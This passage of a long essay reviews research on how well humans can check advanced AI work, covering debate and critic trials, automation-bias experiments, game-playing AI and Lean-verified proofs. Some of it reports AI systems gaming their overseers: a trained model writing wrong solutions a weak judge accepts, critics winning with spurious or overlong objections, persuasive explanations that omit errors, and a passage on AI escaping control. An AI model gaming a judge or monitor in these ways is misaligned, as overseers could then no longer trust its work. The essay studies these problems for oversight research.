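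Engels and colleagues also considered what happens if people have to repeat the process for each generation of AI. If each generation has a 10% chance of escaping control, and people can never regain control, the chance that they still have it falls below half after seven generations.

### Human judges and current models

Carro and colleagues ran the largest of the recent human trials, recruiting 507 people online to judge claims about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, each of whom made three contributions of at most 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic, so the judges could not rely on their first impressions.

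In the basic debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change. The debate result is less impressive than the rise suggests, because those judges started well below 50%. The final percentage fits 53 right answers from 92 judges, and judges guessing at random would do at least that well about one time in eleven. But judges in another condition also read debates before they discussed them with each other. Across the two groups, accuracy after the debate was 61.3%, which is hard to attribute to chance. Debate probably helped these judges, although nearly four in ten judgments were still wrong.

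Carro and colleagues tried several ways to make the judgments more accurate. Keeping only those with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised accuracy to 75%, but left just over a quarter of the judgments. When groups voted, with more weight for confident members, their accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy. An operator could therefore improve its checking by asking several people separately, but on these figures a group vote would still be wrong about a third of the time.

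AI judges did not reliably benefit from reading debates. With no false beliefs planted in them, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Panels of AI judges had a further problem when all the judges were copies of one model. Judges in the minority often gave way to the majority, and those that were right did so more often than those that were wrong. This is a small-scale example of Christiano's worry about monitors that share a flaw. When the panel included different models, the judges that were wrong gave way more often. Zhang and colleagues also had one AI model check another's answers to difficult science questions. The answers it accepted without changes were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

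### When a critic helps an AI judge

Elasky and colleagues tried to explain why debate works for some judges and not for others. In their version, one model proposes a solution and a critic says whether it agrees, and neither has to defend an assigned position. They tested five pairs of stronger and weaker models on 976 programming problems and 120 visual reasoning puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark.

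Debate beat consultancy for three of the five pairs and made no significant difference for the other two. Judges were scored on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Scores rose by 7 to 16 points for the three successful pairs, mostly because judges stopped accepting wrong solutions.

The successful pairs were those in which the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the unsuccessful pairs, judges checked far less once they had a critic's response and treated its disagreement as evidence in itself, so a critic can weaken the checking it is meant to support. This explanation is a hypothesis, because there were only five pairs and the successful ones also contained the more capable models.

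Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. An operator with little time might therefore get most of the benefit of a debate from one independent critique.

### Training with a critic

A critic might also keep a system honest during training. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on difficult math problems, with a weaker model as the judge. They compared ordinary training, in which the judge sees only the solution, with debate training, in which a second copy of the model tries to convince the judge that the solution is wrong. The judge never saw the answer key, but the researchers used it to monitor the training.

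Under ordinary training, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's scores kept rising. The model was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Under debate training, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training with the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed a little under half the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

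A weaker judge was easier to fool, but another round of debate made up for this. In early runs the critic's objections grew longer and longer, and it won nearly every time because the judge favoured longer ones. Limiting each critique to 150 words fixed this. Kenton and colleagues think critics will probably learn to fool the judge unless something restrains them. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), with easier problems and less capable models, solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

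A critic may need more space than the word limit allows to make a good objection clear. This could be a serious problem with the grid plan, where explaining how two distant steps combine to cause a blackout may take more than 150 words.

### Plans the judges could have understood

No judge in these trials had to approve a plan that they could not have understood at all. People who had not seen a QuALITY story could have read it in half an hour. Carro's judges could have looked up mirror life, and conventional programs could mark the mathematics and coding answers. Each trial made it harder for judges to find the right answer, but most of the human judges could have worked it out with more time or information.

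The hidden-text trials are especially unlike the grid case. A judge who hasn't read a story can understand a quotation from it immediately, but engineers shown step 17,000 still don't know how it interacts with the rest of the plan.

Researchers need the right answer to score a judge, so they choose tasks that have one. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods, notes that open-ended work by AI agents often has no such answers. It describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical and says it is too early to rank debate against rival methods for systems in use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) says there is no documented case of a leading AI company using these methods in production.

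An answer key also lets researchers discard versions that fail. Kenton and colleagues could confirm that training with short critiques kept accuracy up, but the grid operator would have to choose its method without knowing which one worked. In the trials, the researchers also scored only the judge's verdict. They did not measure what else a debate may convey, which Holland and colleagues examined in their mathematical model.

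In other respects, the trials may understate how well humans could check plans. Wen's evaluators had three minutes for a story, while the grid operator could give forty engineers a month. It could also select judges by their past accuracy, train them and let them use simulators. The judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* differed enough to suggest that selection alone might help a good deal.

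The results count against the strongest version of the claim that people cannot check what they don't understand. With a critic's help, a judge can sometimes reject work it could rarely have done itself. In one of Elasky's successful pairs, the judge solved 12.5% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles on its own, while the model it was judging solved 62.5%. But the critic could point to something small and specific that the judge could check, such as an example grid that the proposed answer did not fit. The trials provide little evidence about plans whose flaws nobody can demonstrate so briefly, which are the kind of flaws that obfuscated arguments rely on.

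Researchers could get closer to the grid case by using a puzzle whose answer an exhaustive computer search has established but no expert can explain. They could then score the judges' answers against the search result, and compare debate, critiques and simply trusting the adviser's record. The trial would still not reproduce the operator's long wait for results, because the search would have settled the answer before the judges began.

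## Experiments and surveys on accepting machine advice

The judges in those trials knew their job was to decide whether an AI system was right, but a grid engineer has other work to do and may take a system's advice without examining it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own correct judgement. Psychologists measure it by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow the wrong advice.

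### A robot that disagreed at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had people identify targets in a simulated drone war. In each of 12 trials, a participant saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with an ally symbol. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to identify it as enemy or ally from memory. After a robot gave its opinion, the participant chose again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but it agreed or disagreed at random. Participants never learned whether they had been right.

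| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| First choices that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Choices reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final choices that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

UC Merced's press account, *Study* (2024), describes this as a fall in accuracy from about 70% to about 50%, but that is true only of the trials in which the robot disagreed. When it agreed, participants almost always kept their first choice, so their accuracy hardly changed. Across all trials, accuracy would have fallen to roughly 63% in the laboratory and 53% online.

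The robot's appearance and physical presence made little difference. A life-sized humanoid in the room had no more influence than the same robot on a screen, and online participants reversed 65% of their choices even when a box-like machine displayed the objection as text.

It was reasonable for participants to change their minds. They were only about 55% confident in their first choices, and the online group rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Anyone who believes that should usually switch when the robot disagrees. Participants also couldn't easily tell from the rate of disagreement that the robot was unreliable. A robot as accurate as the laboratory participants, with independent errors, would have disagreed with them about five times in 12, and this one disagreed about six times. The participants' mistake was to assume that the robot was competent when it had no track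 record. Holbrook told UC Merced that people see AI do amazing things in one domain and expect the same in another. A grid operator could make this mistake by trusting a planner with other work when it has only ever rebuilt village substations.

People who kept a choice after the robot agreed also became about 16 points more confident in it, although the robot's agreement was worthless. An operator could be reassured in the same way when a second AI system endorses a plan, even if that system would not have noticed a fault.

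The participants were not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military targeting. But the task, like the grid plan, gave people no way to go back and check the evidence themselves.

### Wrong answers from a chatbot

In the experiments in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), people often didn't check machine advice that they could have checked. The experiments used seven short questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

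In the first experiment, 359 people answered such questions in a laboratory. About a third worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. Participants with access opened the chatbot for slightly more than half the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

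Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where a person hands over one task and remains in charge of the reasoning.

The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many participants would have given the tempting answer anyway. A fairer comparison is with people who worked alone, who got 45.8% of the questions right. People with a chatbot got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was not. Those averages include questions that participants answered without opening the chatbot. If an unopened chatbot had no effect, consulting it raised accuracy by about 46 percentage points when it was right and lowered accuracy by about 27 when it was wrong.

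The same figures suggest that access to a chatbot that was wrong half the time still raised average accuracy from about 46% to 51%. If people kept using it the same way, it would have to be wrong on more than about 64% of questions to lower their average accuracy. A firm that judged AI advice by average results would therefore have good reason to keep using it, even though its staff accepted most of the errors. Judging by average results is sensible when all errors are about equally serious, as in a quiz, but not when approving a grid plan in which one error could black out the country.

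The chatbot also made people more confident. Those with access rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for those who worked alone, and their confidence didn't fall significantly as the number of wrong answers increased.

### Deadlines, bonuses and feedback

If rivals are moving fast, people will often have to judge advice in a hurry. Shaw and Nave gave some of the 485 participants in their second experiment only 30 seconds for each question. This deadline lowered accuracy on questions without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%, but it did not make people noticeably more willing to follow wrong advice. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% without a deadline. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, those with a deadline still got 71.3% of questions right when it was accurate. Reliable advice is therefore more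 valuable under a deadline, which gives a hurried firm a reason to depend on it.

In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without bonuses or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they were better at telling the two apart.

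| Share of questions answered correctly | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| With access, chatbot right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| With access, chatbot wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

People in the second group did better in every row, but when the chatbot was wrong, they still scored about 19 points lower than they did without it. The experiment didn't separate the effects of money and feedback. This matters because an operator can pay its engineers to be careful, but it can't tell them whether a national grid plan was sound until they have built it.

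In the first experiment, participants who trusted AI more followed more of its wrong answers, and those who scored higher on an intelligence test of seven short puzzles followed fewer. This is another reason to select reviewers carefully, although such a short test is weak evidence of who would review a grid well.

### Advice people could not explain

Di Prisco and Dello Russo (2026), in *Sensemaking and AI*, studied people who accept advice without being able to say why it is right. Participants completed four number puzzles. The first three followed a simple rising pattern, but the researchers told half the participants that their third solution was wrong, whatever they had answered. For the fourth puzzle, some could ask for a suggestion from an AI tool that was supposedly 70% accurate. It suggested 4, 12, 40, 28, 36, which doesn't fit a rising pattern.

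Among the 93 people who saw the suggestion, those who had just been told they were wrong had three times the odds of accepting it, an increase in probability from about one in six to nearly two in five. Only three people both accepted the suggestion and could explain it. The others who accepted it did so even though the researchers had said they would halve the bonus for any answer without an explanation.

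The second experiment, in which fifty students thought aloud while they solved the puzzles, suggests an explanation. Those who had been told they were wrong spent an average of 106 seconds trying to explain the AI's suggestion, compared with 41 seconds for the others. Of the eleven students who accepted the suggestion, seven had stopped looking for their own solution once they saw it. These seven treated the AI's answer as correct and spent the rest of their time trying to justify it. Effort alone is therefore poor evidence that someone is checking an answer. An engineer who studied step 17,000 of the grid plan for a week could spend the whole week trying to justify disconnecting the substation.

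In the third experiment, all 163 participants were told that their third solution was wrong. About 90% of those who got no suggestion then solved the fourth puzzle, compared with only 65% of those who got an absurd suggestion with no valid pattern. IESEG's *Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?*, a summary from di Prisco's business school, says that blind reliance is even stronger when the advice is clearly wrong or absurd. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference in blind acceptance between the absurd suggestion and one that fitted the earlier pattern was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for personal characteristics (p = 0.062 without the adjustment). The comparison is also slightly unfair, since anyone who accepts an absurd suggestion must do so without a valid explanation.

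The better-supported finding is that people become more willing to accept opaque advice after an unexpected failure. For example, a grid operator's engineers would have good reason to doubt themselves after a blackout that was impossible according to their models, but the AI system might have no data on such a blackout either.

Most people in the first experiment rejected the suggestion, including many who had just been told they were wrong. They still had an alternative answer, from the pattern they were familiar with. An engineer who has no alternative to a 40,000-step plan may find it harder to reject the plan.

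### When an explanation is worth checking

Earlier studies had found that having an AI system explain its advice usually did not stop people from accepting wrong advice, and sometimes made them trust it more. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that people were reasonably choosing not to check an explanation when checking it took as much work as doing the task.

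In five studies, 731 online workers had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, any path it gave as an explanation went through a wall. The researchers measured over-reliance as how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers.

- **Highlighted path.** Drawing the AI's path on the maze reduced over-reliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares. It made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25, which people could solve more easily themselves.
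- **Written directions.** A list such as "left, up, right, up" did not reduce over-reliance in mazes of any size, because following it through a maze is hard work.
- **Marked error.** In the hardest mazes, the researchers turned the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.
- **Larger bonus.** People relied less on wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

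Most of the argument can be put as a simple calculation. Let *q* be the chance that the advice is wrong, *B* the value of avoiding an error, and *c* the least effort needed to check. Checking is worthwhile only if *q* × *B* is greater than *c*. An explanation changes this calculation only if it lowers *c*, so checking the explanation has to take less effort than doing the task.

For example, someone who expects one wrong answer in five and can earn a 50-cent bonus should be willing to put up to 10 cents' worth of effort into checking. That is about 30 seconds at the study's usual pay of $4 for 20 minutes. With a one-cent bonus, it is less than a second, so people can over-rely on the advice without being lazy or irrational.

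An explanation of the grid plan that gives a reason for each of the 40,000 steps and describes how they interact would be about as hard to check as the plan itself. It would be like written directions through an enormous maze, and these studies suggest it would not make engineers much more likely to catch a bad plan. Unlike the maze workers, the engineers couldn't solve the problem themselves, so they would have to rely on the system or reject its plan. The explanation might even do harm if a regulator took its length as a sign that somebody had checked it.

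A certificate is more like the path that turns blue. The hospital proof, for instance, replaces a very long inspection with a short mechanical test. Explanations this easy to check are still uncommon. Vasconcelos said in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) that AI developers had few techniques that made checking the output much less work than doing the task by hand, and that perhaps they needed to build some.

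The same calculation gives some reason for optimism. Avoiding a national blackout is worth so much that the operator should be willing to pay for months of checking, even if the chance of an error is tiny. But an engineer with a fixed salary and a deadline may gain little from extra checking, just as the chemicals firm would pay for only a small part of the disaster it might cause. To get the checking it wants, the operator would have to give engineers enough time and reward them for finding faults.

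### Explanations that persuade

In the maze studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues paired every wrong answer with an explanation that exposed the mistake, so that faulty explanations would not confuse the results. An AI system that writes its own explanations might leave out the detail that exposes its mistake, such as a wall blocking its route through the maze.

This is a bigger problem if the system is very persuasive. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in June 2026 that AI systems can be more persuasive than expert humans. A convincing explanation is evidence for a plan only if good plans are more likely than bad ones to come with one. Persuasion isn't necessarily deceptive, though, and a true explanation is more useful if people find it convincing.

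Suppose one plan in ten is bad, and engineers find the explanations convincing for 90% of good plans and 30% of bad ones. A convincing explanation then lowers the chance that a plan is bad from 10% to 3.6%. If a more persuasive system can write convincing explanations for 85% of bad plans, the chance falls only to 9.5%. The engineers would feel equally sure either way, so they couldn't tell from their own reaction that the explanations had become almost worthless as a check.

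When Wen and colleagues trained models to win approval, people accepted more of the models' wrong answers. An opponent may help, since judges in Khan's debates were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. A persuasive explanation is therefore most dangerous when nobody equally capable has been asked to challenge it.

### Reasons to expect more resistance

People do not always defer to machines. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. Participants who had seen the model perform, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the person. If people reacted this way to a superintelligent planner, they might reject its good plans after seeing it fail once.

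These results fit with the experiments on over-reliance because people seem to lose trust quickly, but only if they find out about the errors. Holbrook's participants never saw the robot make a mistake they could recognise. Vasconcelos and colleagues withheld feedback during the main part of their studies because people are especially sensitive to seeing algorithms err. In the chatbot experiments, people rejected about twice as many wrong answers when they had bonuses and immediate feedback. If a planner's faults appeared years later, or only in rare combinations of events, people would have little occasion to lose trust in it.

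Aversion isn't a form of checking either, because someone who rejects all of a system's advice after one mistake turns down its good plans along with its bad ones. Rejecting everything would also be hard to keep up in the markets that Cotra and Piper describe.

People may also be warier of moral advice from machines. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, found that participants often doubted whether a robot adviser understood right and wrong. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of those advised by the robot said they had followed it blindly, and those who agreed with it gave reasons of their own. That is encouraging for decisions such as which districts should lose power first, provided people notice that the decision is a moral one. But this evidence comes from participants' own accounts of their reasons, and people can be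 influenced by advice and then sincerely describe the conclusion as their own.

Making people answerable for their decisions might encourage them to check a machine's advice. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) studied airline pilots in simulated flights during which the automation sometimes failed. Pilots who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to verify its information against other instruments, and they made fewer errors. But telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance had no significant effect. The pilots who felt accountable may simply have been more careful people. The study therefore supports choosing conscientious reviewers more than it supports formally holding every reviewer accountable.

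A pilot can also check another instrument, but the engineer responsible for step 17,000 may have nothing independent to check it against, however much she wants to verify it. Accountability might then only push her to defer, for the same reason that liability based on carelessness might.

### Losing the skills needed to check

The experiments so far measured whether people used the abilities they already had, but regular reliance on AI may leave people with fewer abilities. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a randomised trial with 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. Half could use an AI assistant during the tasks, and everyone then took a quiz without it.

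Programmers who used the assistant scored 50% on the quiz on average, and those who worked without it scored 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a person most needs to supervise an AI programmer. Those with the assistant finished their work about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Programmers who asked it to explain ideas did better on the quiz than those who let it do the work, but they chose for themselves how to use it, so the trial does not establish that asking for explanations caused the difference.

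The trial measured learning over a single short session, so it could not show whether experienced programmers lose skills they already have or whether the people with the assistant would have caught up later. Records of how teams review AI-written code and how doctors perform after working with AI provide more direct evidence on those questions.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers of industrial plants automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave a person to watch over it and take control when something goes wrong. But operators who rarely run the process by hand get worse at it, and the failures that require their help are often unusual and difficult. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training their operators.

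She also identified a problem that practice wouldn't solve. If a computer makes decisions because it can process more information than a person, and faster, the person can't check in real time that each decision is right. The operator can judge only whether the results seem acceptable. If people installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

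Bainbridge was writing about control rooms, where alarms and known physical limits give an operator some independent reasons to step in. Her argument doesn't rule out certificates, but it suggests that the grid operator's forty engineers might be less able to judge the tenth AI-designed project than the first. By then they would also have a longer record of success to reassure them, and a younger engineer might never have planned a network herself.

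### What users and researchers say

In 2025, the University of Melbourne and KPMG published a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Of the employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without checking its accuracy. More than half said AI had led them to make mistakes in their work.

The survey's 66% and the results of the chatbot experiments measure different things. The 66% is the share of people who have ever relied on unchecked output, so it includes someone who skips one check a year. In the three experiments combined, participants accepted faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to Kyle Orland's report for Ars Technica, *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. The 73.2% includes cases where someone checked an answer carefully but missed the mistake.

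A better comparison would ask people how often they check advice and then observe how often they actually do. The two rates may differ. Shaw and Nave's participants felt more confident with a chatbot that was wrong about half the time, so people who rely on bad advice may not realise they should have checked it. Surveys may also overcount checking if people think they have checked an answer when they have only read its explanation.

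AI researchers doubt that AI systems will soon explain their decisions reliably. In a 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked them whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices, meaning that the system would correctly explain its internal decision-making in a way humans could understand. Only 20% of respondents thought this more likely than not. The survey is three years old, and expertise in building AI systems does not make someone good at forecasting them. But if the majority is right, an engineer who checks the reason a system gives for disconnecting a substation may be checking something that played no part in its decision.

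## Records from games, mathematics, medicine and weather forecasting

The volunteers in those experiments worked with an unfamiliar machine for a short session. Go players, mathematicians, doctors and weather forecasters have had longer to get used to machine answers that they could not at first explain. In each field, people found something to rely on in place of an explanation, and the grid operator might hope to use it too.

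### Go and chess

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. AlphaGo estimated that a human would choose its 37th move in the second game about once in 10,000 times, and some commentators thought the move was a mistake. AlphaGo won that game and won the match four games to one.

People could accept the result without understanding the move, because the rules of Go settle who has won. A game also lasts only a few hours, and the loser can play again the next day. But in the fourth game Lee played a surprising move of his own, AlphaGo replied with a mistake, and for several moves afterward its estimates still put it ahead. Anyone relying on these estimates would have learned of the mistake too late to correct it.

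Human players caught up with some of this within a few years. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) used a Go program to rate 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The professionals' decisions improved significantly after programs became superhuman. They also tried new moves more often, and the new moves were better than before. Since a program did the rating, players who had only memorised the openings that programs play would also have scored higher. But strong programs became freely available from late 2017, so players could also try as many different replies as they liked and see how the evaluation changed. The grid operator can experiment in the same way with a simulator, though a simulator leaves out parts of the real grid, while a Go program works with the complete rules of the game.

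Researchers have also tried to teach people directly what a program has learned. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind system, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. For *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's internal activity for concepts that rarely appear in human games. Four top grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions, and the researchers concluded that people could grasp the knowledge.

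Four players are too few to say how much grandmasters in general would gain, and practice may account for some of the improvement. The researchers also discarded concepts they could not teach to another neural network. The result therefore shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but it does not show how many they can never learn.

Chess also has the longest record of people working alongside stronger machines. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament that allowed any combination of people and programs, ahead of grandmasters who had programs of their own. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, credited the amateurs' skill in guiding their machines. Human help still seemed to add something in the early 2010s. By the late 2010s, about twenty years after IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, a player who overruled a leading program at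 normal speeds was much more likely to make its move worse than better. An engineer's veto over a grid plan might also be useful for only a limited time. Chess players could test whether human help was still useful by playing matches with and without it, but a grid operator can't run a country's grid both ways under the same conditions.

A long winning record can also hide a serious weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program only to beat KataGo, which plays far better than any human. The program won more than 97% of its games, mostly by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones that it then failed to defend. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 games out of 15. KataGo had played millions of games, but almost none against opponents trying to exploit this weakness. Its losses did little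 harm, and its developers could respond by training it on the losing positions. If a flaw in an AI's plan caused a blackout, serious harm would occur before anyone could retrain the AI.

### Proofs too long to read

Mathematicians faced the problem in 1976, forty years before move 37, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries always differ. They reduced the proof to checking nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries, and a computer did much of the checking. No person could repeat the calculation by hand, and many mathematicians were uneasy about accepting it. In 1997, a second team published a simpler proof with only 633 arrangements, but checking them still required a computer. Mathematicians understand the strategy of both proofs, but neither gives a short reason why four colours are enough.

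In 2005, Georges Gonthier settled most of the remaining doubts by completing a formal proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of stacking spheres is denser than the one greengrocers use for oranges. After four years, twelve referees said they were 99% sure the proof was right, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. To remove the remaining doubt, Hales began a project in 2003 to have a computer check the whole proof, which took until August 2014.

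### What a proof checker confirms

Lean, the proof checker behind most of the results of 2026, works in two stages. A large outer program translates what a person or an AI system has written into a very simple logical language. A small inner program, the kernel, then checks the translation and rejects any step that does not follow. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor who can tell whether a company's accounts add up without knowing anything about the business. Errors in the outer program do little harm because the kernel checks its output.

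The kernel can confirm a theorem, but a person has to read the statement and every definition it uses to check that it is the theorem people care about. If a grid model's definition of "hospital" omitted maternity clinics, a proof that every hospital had two power supplies could pass while the clinics lost power.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explained how to interpret such claims in a post on his blog Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He warned that AI-generated Lean code needs several tests before anyone relies on it. Eight days later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean code. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and it bears on how the prime numbers are distributed.

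The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in it. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) They had applied Buzzard's four tests:

- **Is the statement right?** Mathlib already contained the Riemann hypothesis, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined the wording. Alpöge did not write it, and it fits on one line.
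- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people ran it without errors and got the same file.
- **Does it prove that statement?** Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the same.
- **Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a flaw in Lean?** Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it. For two of them there is a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

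The volunteers had no sign that Claude had hidden anything, but they ran these last checks on an inert copy of the proof, where malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere. Lean has had a bug that could let a false proof through, but as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out, two kernels written in different languages are unlikely to share such a bug.

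People therefore had to understand only one line and the definitions behind it, not 17 million lines. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that nobody outside Alpöge's team had yet confirmed that his statement matched the actual problem. This seems to be wrong for the Riemann hypothesis, since the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified that match on 21 November.

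This was much faster than the sixteen years that the Kepler conjecture took. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI, months before Alpöge's announcement. Mathematicians were still working through it when the checkers finished with a proof hundreds of times longer. When a certificate exists, waiting for people to understand the work may be a far slower way to find out whether it is right.

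### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of results. A little under half came with certificates in the form of Lean code. Within a day, the company withdrew three of the manuscripts, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. None of the three had Lean code. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

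People had not checked all of the roughly 400 manuscripts without Lean code, so the three withdrawals among them do not establish a low error rate. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). In mid-November, Xena noted that nobody had systematically run the necessary tests on the manuscripts that did have Lean code. Even when checking takes little effort, people may not do it. Volunteers checked the Riemann proof in a day, but it concerned the most famous problem in mathematics, and they have not shown the same interest in several hundred obscure problems.

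The release is also a poor track record for judging the model. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI set the model about 4,000 problems, so OpenAI published results on roughly one in eleven. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failures as well. Without them, nobody can estimate how often the model's initial proofs are correct. A grid operator would want to know that rate for a planner that had no proof checker to filter its work.

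A certificate can also be sound when the explanation that comes with it is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They wrote a deliberately faulty proof of this, which factors the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and claims that neither factor can be negative, although *x* − 1 is negative whenever *x* is below 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to translate the argument into Lean, it used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and wrote a valid proof, which Lean accepted. Anyone who heard only that the proof had passed might have trusted the faulty version.

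Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for fluid flow. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, but the corresponding Lean theorem requires five, so Lean confirmed a weaker claim. They do not say that the paper is wrong. Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

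They also prove that in general no algorithm can guarantee a faithful translation from ordinary mathematical prose into formal language. This is a worst case, as with Wentworth's stopping programs, and an author can avoid much of the difficulty by writing clearly. But the problem would be serious in practice for the grid operator, whose engineers might study a readable account of the plan and then approve a certified formal version that differed from it at step 17,000.

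### What a proof is worth if nobody understands it

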